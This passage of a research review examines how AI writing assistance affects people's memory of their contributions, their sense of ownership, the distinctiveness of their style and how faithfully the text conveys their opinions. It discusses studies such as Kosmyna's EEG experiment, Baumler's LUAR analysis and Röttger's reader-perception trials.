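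When participants had the idea themselves and the chatbot wrote the sentence, they still identified the idea's source correctly 64% of the time. People generally remember what they generate better than what they read, which may have partly preserved their memory of which ideas were their own.

Some of the recorded errors may not be errors. "With AI" meant that a participant had used the chatbot, but a person could type their own idea into it and paste back a tidier version. If they later said the idea was their own, the study would count that answer as wrong. The test was also harder in some ways than remembering ordinary writing, since participants wrote 40 short answers in one session to problems they had not chosen. People probably remember the origin of personal writing, such as a wedding vow, better than that of a sentence about ocean plastic.

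Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping the AI's role consistent, for instance by using it only for ideas or only for editing. This may help people work out later which contributions were theirs, but the experiment did not test it. The result would still mix human and AI work, as is normal given how often people ask ChatGPT to modify their own text.

### Quoting one's own essay

A writer can lose track of wording much faster than that. In a four-month study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each person used the same method for three sessions, while the researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and interviewed them afterwards. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who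 had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

The ChatGPT group was significantly worse than the other two at quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier. People who had used a search engine quoted about as well as those who had written unaided. In the interviews, the ChatGPT group reported the least ownership of their essays, the search group more, and the unaided group the most.

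Poor quoting is to be expected from people who did not have to compose the sentences. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a review of research on handing mental work to machines, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report that people are less likely to remember information when they can store it externally, partly because they put less effort into learning it. But a student who cannot quote a paragraph because ChatGPT wrote it may still know that ChatGPT wrote it.

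The study attracted a lot of press coverage, mostly for its EEG results, which are its weakest part. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that brain connectivity was strongest in unaided writers and weakest in ChatGPT users. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, object that Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 analyses without explaining clearly how they chose them or corrected for running so many. Their study also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer such connections did not necessarily mean less brain activity. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the unaided group. Even if connectivity was weaker in ChatGPT users, this might reflect shifting attention or low motivation.

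Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants, almost three times as many as this one had. Some comparisons between essay topics used two to four essays per group. They also doubt that repeating a sentence word for word is a good test of learning, because a person can understand an argument without remembering its wording, and ChatGPT's sentences may be harder to memorise. They add that the low ownership ratings may simply be accurate, since these people had written so little.

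Stanković and colleagues' most damaging point is that the paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. According to the abstract, people who had first written alone and then used ChatGPT remembered more, which suggests that it helps to start without AI. But according to the results section, the former ChatGPT users did better at quoting correctly. With only 18 people and two contradictory accounts, the session cannot support a conclusion about whether to write alone or use AI first. In Brazil, Evangelista argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* (2026) that the study's problems are epistemological as well as technical.

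On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues themselves call the study preliminary and note that they recruited from a few neighbouring institutions and tested only one chatbot. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the question of whether language models make people dumber, and ask journalists not to write of "brain rot". Neither page addresses the statistical objections, and nobody appears to have directly replicated the experiment.

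Later work gives the memory and ownership findings some indirect support. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) treats them as a limited signal and sets the EEG results aside. It also describes a 2025 randomised study by Barcaui in which students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored lower on a test 45 days later than those who used traditional study methods. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own answer before it replied, and another blurred its reply unless they held down four keys. All six increased feelings of ownership compared with an ordinary chatbot, but their effects on recall and recognition were less consistent, so a writer can feel more ownership of a text without remembering it better.

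### Measuring reuse in the text

Researchers can also look for the AI's contribution in the finished text, without relying on the writer's memory. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which a man waits for an old friend who turns out to be a policeman. Participants analyzed the man's decision to wait and retold the ending from the policeman's point of view. Each participant got an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks, which was a complete answer if it was for the analysis and a bulleted outline if it was for the retelling.

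Two people writing about the same story will share some words anyway, so Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the suggestion for its task, including texts by people who had never seen it. In the analysis task, vocabulary overlap with the complete answer (the words found in both texts as a share of all the different words in either) was 12.8% among people who had seen that answer and 10.4% among those who had not. Texts by people who had seen it were also closer to it in structure and in positive or negative tone, though not reliably in meaning. The outline reliably affected only the tone of the retellings.

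These differences are modest, and Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory. The two tasks differed in both the kind of help and the kind of writing, so either could explain why the complete answer left more traces. But the result fits with the essay experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), where direct copying was rare but 64% to 94% of people with AI access, depending on the condition, had text that overlapped with the model's.

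Participants' own accounts differed from the overlap measurements. Of the 47 participants, 37 said they had used the suggestion. Most of these said it had given them direction, and only ten mentioned wording or paraphrasing. More people reported using the outline (22) than the complete answer (15), although the complete answer left more measurable traces. This doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own text, because an outline can guide a whole scene without supplying many of its words. Welzel and Vincent also did not compare each person's account with that person's overlap score.

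They then built an editor where writers paste in any AI output they consult, and bars at the side of the screen show how closely the draft matches it as they type. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting a passage, and another tried to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". A third concluded from the bars that they could rely on the AI more. The test shows how writers might use such a tool, but it was too small to establish whether the tool works.

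The student's wish for lower bars also carries a risk, because the easiest way to reduce overlap is to paraphrase, which leaves the AI's idea in the writer's own words. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people most often forgot where an idea had come from when the idea was the AI's and the wording was their own.

### Disclosure from memory

So people can leave the AI out of the byline because they have forgotten its part, as well as because of the AI Ghostwriter Effect or fear of what readers will think. Zindulka and colleagues note that journals and courts may ask for an account of AI use months after the writing. A sincere answer may then give the AI too little credit or too much, since participants also credited it with some sentences they had written alone. Conscientious writers may be especially likely to misremember which ideas were theirs, because they rework what the model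 gives them. If Mara had put the chatbot's line about work into her own words, she would have been more likely to remember it later as her own insight.

A saved chat is better evidence than memory, at least for wording. It is less reliable for ideas, because it can show that the model suggested an idea but not whether the writer had already thought of it. A writer's declaration of which parts were theirs is therefore more trustworthy when made on the day of writing, with the chat still open, than when made from memory the following month.

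People's feeling that a text is "mine" may rest on a false memory of how it was written, even though the feeling itself can't be false in the way a claim about the text's source can. Most of the ownership experiments ended while people still knew what the AI had done. Surveys such as the one by Raichura and colleagues cover AI-assisted work in general, so pupils had to rely on what they remembered of it. If people gradually forget how much the AI contributed, their sense of ownership may grow.

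## Does AI-assisted text still sound like its writer?

Writers may forget what the AI contributed, but their habitual style leaves traces in the text that researchers can measure without relying on their memory. Mara's brother might notice that her apology has none of her usual jokes. A computer can make a similar but rougher comparison across hundreds of texts if it has samples of what each person writes alone.

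### How to measure style

Older methods of measuring style count features such as commas, contractions or small grammatical words like "the" and "of". Many recent studies use a style embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts by the same author get similar numbers. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes one widely used program, LUAR, which was trained on posts from the discussion site Reddit and turns an author's text into 512 numbers.

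*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program learns to represent texts as lists of numbers without being given a definition of style. An algorithm takes pairs of texts and adjusts the program so that the lists become more similar for texts by the same author and less similar for texts by different authors. The individual numbers have no meaning of their own, such as "uses many commas", and the lists are only useful for comparing texts.

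A program could learn to recognise people by their topics rather than their style, since someone who always writes about fishing is easy to identify. Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts, which removed nearly half of all words. The resulting programs were still almost as good at finding other texts by the same author, so they must rely largely on style. But *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) found that the distances between authors in a LUAR-type embedding still track topic as well as style, though they track style more closely. In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the influence of topic by training on near-exact paraphrases that differ only in style.

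The next step is to compare two lists, each of which can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the arrows' lengths multiplied together. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and gave (4, 3) for Mara's own texts, (0, 5) for the chatbot's raw draft and (5, 12) for a version she edited heavily. These arrows have lengths of 5, 5 and 13.

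| Comparison | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw draft and Mara's own texts | (0×4 + 5×3) / (5×5) | 0.60 |
| Edited draft and Mara's own texts | (5×4 + 12×3) / (13×5) | 0.86 |
| Edited draft and raw draft | (5×0 + 12×5) / (13×5) | 0.92 |

Editing has made the draft much more like Mara's writing, yet it is still closer to the chatbot's.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) reports average LUAR similarity scores of 0.76 for blog posts by the same person and 0.63 for posts by two different people. AI imitations of a blogger scored about 0.5 against that blogger's real posts, below the average for two different people. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), the averages for product reviews of about 700 words were 0.80 for the same author and 0.63 for different authors. A randomly chosen same-author pair would score higher than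 a randomly chosen different-author pair about 96% of the time.

These scores depend on how much text is compared. Sawant compared sets of five posts; with single posts, the average score for two different people fell from 0.63 to 0.40. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Editing vows and apologies

Baumler and colleagues used LUAR to test whether people can edit an AI draft until it sounds like them. They recruited 100 people online and analysed 81, excluding anyone who didn't finish or edited none of the drafts. Each participant chose six of eight kinds of text in which they wanted their own voice to come across, including wedding vows, apologies, eulogies and letters of condolence. For four of these, they edited drafts that o4-mini had written from their notes, and they wrote the other two alone. On average, they rated the importance of personal style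 in these tasks at 4.7 out of 5.

The researchers first tested six embedding programs on the texts that people had written alone. LUAR performed best on this kind of writing. Given one text, it ranked the same person's other text first among 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. StyleDistance did so 25% of the time.

Baumler and colleagues report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

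| What they compared | Result | Size (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unaided texts, before and after editing | Higher after editing | 0.55 |
| Similarity to AI text, before and after editing | Lower after editing | −0.41 |
| Edited draft's similarity to the writer's unaided texts and to AI text | Closer to AI text | −1.43 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited and unaided | Edited texts more alike | 1.42 |
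| Similarity between different people's texts, edited and raw AI | Edited texts less alike | −0.69 |

For the tasks where people cared most about style, editing raised the text's average similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69. This closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the two scores. The AI texts in this comparison were drafts for the tasks that the participant had done alone, so a shared subject did not inflate either score.

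People's edits added some of their own style to the drafts, as well as making them sound more human. An edited draft resembled its editor's unaided writing more than it resembled other participants' (a difference of 0.56). But it resembled other people's edited drafts more than it resembled the editor's unaided writing (a difference of 1.14). The text people left in was much the same from one person to the next. A second embedding program led to the same conclusions, and an AI detector also rated the texts as less AI-like after editing.

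The comparison somewhat disadvantages people, because a person's style varies more from text to text than a model's does. In Sawant's experiment, AI texts imitating different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.86 to each other, whereas real posts by a single blogger reached only 0.76. Even a letter that a participant wrote alone would not have matched their other letters perfectly, so the AI did not cause all of the gap between 0.56 and 1.

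The participants themselves rated the edited drafts as capturing their voice as well as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01), whereas heavy AI users in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reported that their essays were less in their own voice. Asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone and three to use the AI's text as it stood. Participants also found writing alone somewhat more demanding. The 20 who preferred to write alone cared more than the others about the drafts being clichéd or unoriginal, but gave no more weight to style or ownership.

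### What people changed and what they left

One participant edited an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant. They changed "behavior" to "behaviour" and "realize" to "realise", put "wrongly" in brackets before "felt", and added that they regretted causing "a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" About a third of the words changed. The letter's similarity to the participant's own writing rose by 0.20, and the AI detector's rating went from almost certainly machine-written to almost certainly human-written. Another participant changed about a tenth of a chatbot's draft of wedding vows, replacing "My love" with "My soon to be husband" and "quick wit" with "love". They kept the chatbot's phrase "picnic that turned into a dance", and the similarity to their own writing fell slightly.

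In the study, edited drafts had five times as many contractions as the raw ones. Participants replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and "assistance" with "help", and one cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added clichés of their own, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives." Some added religious language to eulogies and condolences. Participants said they corrected facts in about 31% of the drafts, so some of the editing had little to do with style.

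Participants left in much more of the AI's style than they removed. The drafts contained 254 em dashes, which many people associate with AI, and participants removed 23% of them. The words "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" were far more common in AI texts than in unaided ones, but participants deleted each only twice, out of roughly 15 to 30 uses in the drafts. The more people changed a text, the closer it generally came to their own style, whether they made small edits throughout or added a passage in one place.

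### Did the writers miss something, or did the measure?

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for why writers' judgments differed from the embedding results. The first is that people overlook traces of AI. They may know a few famous signs, such as em dashes, and miss the rest, or they may decide that a fluent draft is close enough to what they would have written. The em dash figures give this some support, although writers left most em dashes in too. The second is that the rating procedure could have hidden a difference between the edited and unaided texts. People rated the raw draft just before their edited version, which probably made the edited version seem more personal by contrast, but they rated their unaided texts without such a comparison.

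The second explanation is that the embedding counts features that writers don't care about. One participant added two lines to a birthday message, typing "anotjer" for "another" and leaving out the space after two commas. The message's similarity to the person's own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the typing, it fell to 0.70, so more than two-fifths of the gain had come from the typo and the missing spaces. In this person's unaided texts, none of the six commas had a space after it. The habit is therefore an excellent clue to who wrote the message, but it can identify the writer without expressing anything about them, and they may not consider it part of their voice.

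LUAR scores partly agreed with participants' own ratings, with a correlation of 0.24. Measures of style agree even less with each other. Sawant scored 1,000 AI texts using LUAR, a count of common grammatical words, and a second language model that checked for an author's typical traits. The correlations between the three were all below 0.07. A high LUAR score can also come from copying. In Gupta and Ishihara's comparison of six recent models, Gemini 3 Pro seemed best at imitating an author until they found that it had reused whole sentences and phrases from the author's sample.

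Both explanations accept that the traces are there, because the edited drafts would not otherwise resemble each other so strongly, but they differ on whether the traces matter. Someone who reads the edited vows and means every word has endorsed them in Frankfurt's sense, even if some of the vocabulary is the chatbot's. In *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), an article from TRAILS, the research institute where some of the team work, Baumler warns researchers against implying that a model knows what people sound like better than they do. One test would be to point out the remaining AI features and see whether writers want to remove them. Another would be to ask a spouse or an old friend, who knows the writer's voice and did not edit the draft, whether it sounds like the writer.

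The study's design limits both explanations. With invented details and no real recipient, participants had less reason to refine their wording than someone apologising to a friend. They also wrote different kinds of text with and without AI. A person might be playful in a birthday speech and stiff in a letter of condolence, and LUAR would register that as a difference in style. Baumler and colleagues had only two unaided texts per person for comparison, and they acknowledge that they may have underestimated how well the edited drafts captured people's styles. They also excluded participants who never edited, which removed some of the people most likely to send a draft unchanged.

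### Are people's texts becoming more alike?

A writer can be satisfied with an AI-edited draft that makes them sound more like everyone else who uses the same model. Researchers call this homogenisation and noticed it before ChatGPT was widely used for writing.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 experienced writers produce 300 short argumentative essays. They wrote a third of the essays without AI, a third with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3 and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it, but only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. The average overlap between the main points of two essays on the same topic was 0.166 with InstructGPT, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.154 without AI. These differences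 are small. The passages people typed themselves were as varied as when they wrote without AI, so the similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that ideas alone can have this effect. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories, and some could request plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers who did not know who had used AI rated stories by people with access to five ideas as 8% more novel than unaided ones. But stories by people with access to AI ideas were also more similar to each other. Both experiments mainly measured content, and writers could share plots while keeping very different styles.

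In a later and much larger study that looked at style more directly, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and tracked the variation in scores month by month. The variation shrank in all three collections after the release. A rise in AI use tended to come before a fall in variation in stories and abstracts, but not reliably in news articles. These trends can't prove that AI was the cause, because the abstracts had already been growing more uniform and other things changed in those years.

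Sourati and colleagues had AI models rewrite texts people published before ChatGPT existed. The rewrites kept the meaning but generally reduced the variation in complexity, by 21% to 50% where the reduction was statistically significant. Software was also worse at inferring the writer's age, personality or politics from the rewrites, though it still did better than chance. The study used older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro).

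Newer models show the same tendency. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and measured 13 features of style before and after. When the prompt asked them to improve the stories, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. In a story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 changed "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken". When participants in the vows and apologies study put contractions back, they were trying to undo one of these changes.

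Asking a model only to "rewrite" the story made almost no difference, and asking it to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. Van Nuenen then tried to match each improved story to its original among the 300, using the style features. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by chance. The choice of model therefore matters, although this method couldn't match most stories even when GPT-5.4 had edited them.

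Experiments like these rewrite every text in full, which few people do with everything they write. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether research abstracts still reveal their authors' native languages. It found that traces of native language were weaker in abstracts written since language models became common, and weakened much further when a model rewrote all the abstracts. The study treats this larger drop as an upper limit on the current weakening, because many researchers don't use AI for writing and others use it only for parts of a text.

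Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out mathematically what could happen if people gradually adopted the style of the assistant they use. In the simplest case, everyone uses the same unchanging model, and each writer's style settles at a mixture:

long-run style = (1 − λ) × the writer's preferred style + λ × the model's style

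Here λ (lambda) is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. If it is 0.3 for everyone, the differences between writers shrink by 30%, and if it is 1, everyone writes like the model. Models that adapt to each writer can preserve some of the differences. This theory has been tested only on simulated writers, and it assumes that the model's habits carry over into a person's own style. Padmakumar and He saw no sign of such carryover in the sentences people typed themselves, though their writers used the models only briefly.

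Some convergence is harmless. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that shared conventions make texts clearer and easier to judge, and correcting spelling mistakes removes little that readers would miss. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, distinguish variation that carries information about the sender from variation that does not. They had four small, freely available models polish messages that human raters had scored for qualities such as hostility, politeness and irony. One model turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a neutral remark about another incident. A program trained to detect hostility could then no longer distinguish the message's writer from one who had been only mildly dismissive.

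The loss depended on how much the model rewrote. Llama 3.1 replaced 36% of the original wording and preserved only 42% of the hostility signal. Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models, replaced 10% and preserved nearly all of that signal. Both models preserved irony and empathy almost intact.

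## Does the text still say what the writer meant?

Polishing an angry message changes what the reader learns from it, as well as its style. To test whether a reader could learn to compensate, Chen and Chen retrained their hostility detector on polished messages. The retrained detector recovered only 39% of the signal that Llama 3.1 had removed, because messages that differed greatly in hostility had become nearly identical. A language model that was told about the polishing recovered 6%.

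The opinion expressed in a text can change in the same way, so it may differ from what the writer believes. If a chatbot changes Mara's "perhaps" to "certainly", her brother will think she is more certain than she is, whereas a few words she would never use may only make the message seem odd to him.

### Essays about money and happiness

In the first experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot running GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to use however they liked. Of these 55, 27 were heavy users and 28 were light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with the chatbot, by their own estimate and according to their chat records. Twelve of the light users refused to let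 it write any of the essay.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so if 30 of 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 of 100 essays by heavy users would be. One person in the control group concluded that "Money has never and will never lead to happiness", while a heavy user's essay recommended "a balanced approach".

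Heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, and they rated them as somewhat less creative than the control group rated theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result, and they didn't report struggling any less to write it. Light users' ratings were similar to the control group's, and their essays were similar in content to the unaided ones.

In what the researchers call a randomised controlled trial, participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but those who had it chose how much to rely on it. People with no firm view about money, or little interest in the task, may have been the most likely to let the chatbot do the writing, and they might have written neutral essays without it. The headline figure compares only the heavy users with the control group. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

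The researchers also conclude that the AI-generated essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions". They can't know this, because their questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits, not views on money and happiness. Some of the neutral essays may have accurately expressed a neutral opinion.

The published chats show two ways a neutral essay can come about. One heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that it can't bring true happiness by itself. This thesis was already moderate, and the chatbot followed it. The other user asked for an "objective" opening, then a more subjective paragraph, then one that did justice to both, and finally a conclusion. This user never stated a view about money, so if they had one, the chatbot couldn't reflect it in the essay.

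### Asking for grammar and getting a new argument

People who write a draft before asking a model for corrections do give it a view to preserve. The same team tested this case with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the students had then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five different instructions, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

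One of the instructions was to revise the essay for grammar. A student had ended a draft by doubting that America was ready for self-driving cars, and Claude Haiku made these changes:

| Student's draft | Claude Haiku's grammar edit | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reverses the comparison |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Removes the doubt |
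| "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" | Adds a claim about costs |
| No equivalent | "until we can implement them efficiently" | Turns an objection into a condition |

The student's phrases contained no grammatical mistakes. The edited passage doesn't make sense, because it says that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and gives this as a reason for not being ready. A student skimming it for errors could easily miss the problem, since the sentence is fluent and most of its words are familiar.

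The researchers measured such changes across all the essays using embeddings that compare content instead of style. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' general revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. But embeddings reflect wording as well as claims, so a large shift doesn't prove that an essay's position changed.

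The result for grammar also depends heavily on the expert's comments. These dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model given them and asked to fix the grammar has mixed instructions. On one embedding, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them. Someone who pastes in a draft and asks only for grammar corrections can therefore expect much smaller changes than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers' label "minimal" edit is also misleading, because the prompt asked the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

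Pronouns fell by 31% to 56% in those "minimal" edits and by 40% to 60% in general revisions. When students revised their own essays, the frequency of any type of word typically changed by less than 5%. The pronoun count includes "it" and "they", so not every lost pronoun referred to the writer, but the examples show personal language disappearing. Gemini replaced one student's "we are always looking for the 'next thing'" with "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement". Grammar edits made without the expert's comments changed the mix of word types far less.

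Models can also invent experiences for the writer. One student's essay opened with a car crash that injured a roommate's friends on their way to meet the student at a birthday celebration. Asked to expand the essay, GPT-5 mini added "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt", as if the student had been in the car. In the "minimal" edit, it added that the accident "has haunted me".

The same student's first draft weighed both sides and ended with the student saying they would not buy a self-driving car. The student's own revision took a firmer position, arguing that society should not popularise these cars because they would make people less attentive and destroy jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported the "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. Both revisions changed the argument, as revision often does, but only the student could know which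 new position matched what they meant.

The researchers also studied writing with real consequences, using 18,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They chose papers for which a detector had classified one review as human-written and another as AI-generated. The AI reviews commented less on how clearly a paper was written and more on whether others could reproduce its results. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, though the researchers describe the difference as a full point in their abstract. Nobody knows what the reviewers themselves thought of the papers, so the scores can't show whether the AI misrepresented their opinions.

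### How writers come across to blind readers

Another way to find out how a text represents its writer's views is to ask readers, as Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In three experiments, 2,939 British adults wrote about political issues with and without AI. A separate group of 11,091 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated paragraphs from two of these experiments on 29 attributes.

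In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each received three propositions, such as that Britain should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph. Next, the writers had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

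Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no work.

Röttger and colleagues then compared how readers saw the same writer through the two paragraphs. They used the AI paragraphs as the writers had edited them, and left out those whose writers preferred their own version. Even so, AI made a statistically significant difference to all 29 attributes. These are some of the average changes on scales from 0 to 100:

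| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. The odds that a reader would place a writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI. If half of readers placed a writer above a certain level after reading the writer's own paragraph, about 84% would do so after reading the AI version. For income, the odds were 4.4 times as high. Readers were also much more likely to take the writer for a native English speaker.

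Röttger and colleagues found that AI made readers' impressions of writers less accurate. They compared readers' ratings with what the writers had reported about themselves on the same questions. This comparison was needed because a change in readers' impressions could also be an improvement. For example, if someone is confident but writes hesitantly, a more assertive paragraph could give readers a truer picture.

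Writers whose own paragraphs rated near the bottom of the confidence scale came across as 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those near the top gained only 2.6 points. Part of this gap is probably chance, because a paragraph that happened to get unusually low ratings from its ten or so readers would tend to look better in any second comparison. But the ratings of the AI paragraphs were also less spread out overall on 22 of the 29 attributes, so writers became harder to tell apart as people, as well as in their style.

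The model changed readers' impressions less when it was given more of the writer's own text. Averaged over 20 attributes, the change was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. With the writer's whole paragraph, the change fell to 6.0 points when the model was told to "improve" it and 4.8 when told to "rewrite" it. The three models differed very little.

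Later models also tend to make people's claims more confident. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiologist had named a lung disease as one possible explanation for a scan finding, and the model's paraphrase attributed the finding to that disease. On average, the models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of the sentences, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

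Larger models did not solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, 56% of its sentences expressed either more or less certainty than the originals. The direction of the change varied between models. In the same task, GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain about twice as often as it made them sound more certain. Belem and colleagues used another model to judge certainty. That model agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average rater did, but the raters often disagreed with each other.

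### Which changes writers minded

The writers welcomed some of these changes. Röttger and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they would find each kind of change. Seeming clearer averaged 80.8 and seeming more informative 72.5, whereas seeming more politically extreme averaged 35.0. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their opinions, emotions or social background. They tended to be most accepting of the changes that were largest in practice.

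Writers might have let the unwelcome changes through because they didn't know about them. To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning before they edited and again before they chose a paragraph. One version warned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme in their political opinions and less open to changing their minds. Another described welcome changes, and a third described both kinds. None of the warnings had a reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

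Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain writers' choices. That seems right, but a general warning doesn't tell writers whether or where their own paragraph exaggerates their view. Writers in the study may have believed the warning and still seen nothing wrong with what they submitted. A warning that pointed to particular sentences might work better, though the study did not include one.

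### Choosing a less extreme draft

Instructing the model not to distort writers' positions did not clearly reduce the exaggeration. In a third experiment, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to the prompt explaining that AI makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should not distort the writer's position. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the addition and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

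Belem and colleagues had somewhat more success with an instruction to preserve certainty. Together with two other instructions, it brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. But about 40% of the sentences still changed, so an individual writer's claim could still come out too strong.

The method that worked for political extremity was reranking, which means generating several drafts and choosing one by a score. Röttger and colleagues first trained two models on the readers' ratings from the main experiment. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly for it). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The chatbot then wrote ten versions, and each received a penalty:

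penalty = w × the difference between the version's distance from 50 and the writer's distance from 50

The weight w was 0.688 if the version was too extreme and 0.448 if it was too moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme. Suppose the bullet points suggest that a writer's own paragraph would read as 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A version that reads as 78 is 8 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 5.5. One that reads as 61 is 9 points too moderate and gets a penalty of 4.0, so the program would rank it higher. The score measures only how far a version is from the middle, so it works only if the chatbot stays on the writer's side of the argument.

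On average, the predictions missed readers' ratings by about 6 points for AI paragraphs and 9 points for writers' own, about as much as the exaggeration the method was meant to correct. Even so, reranking cut that exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4.

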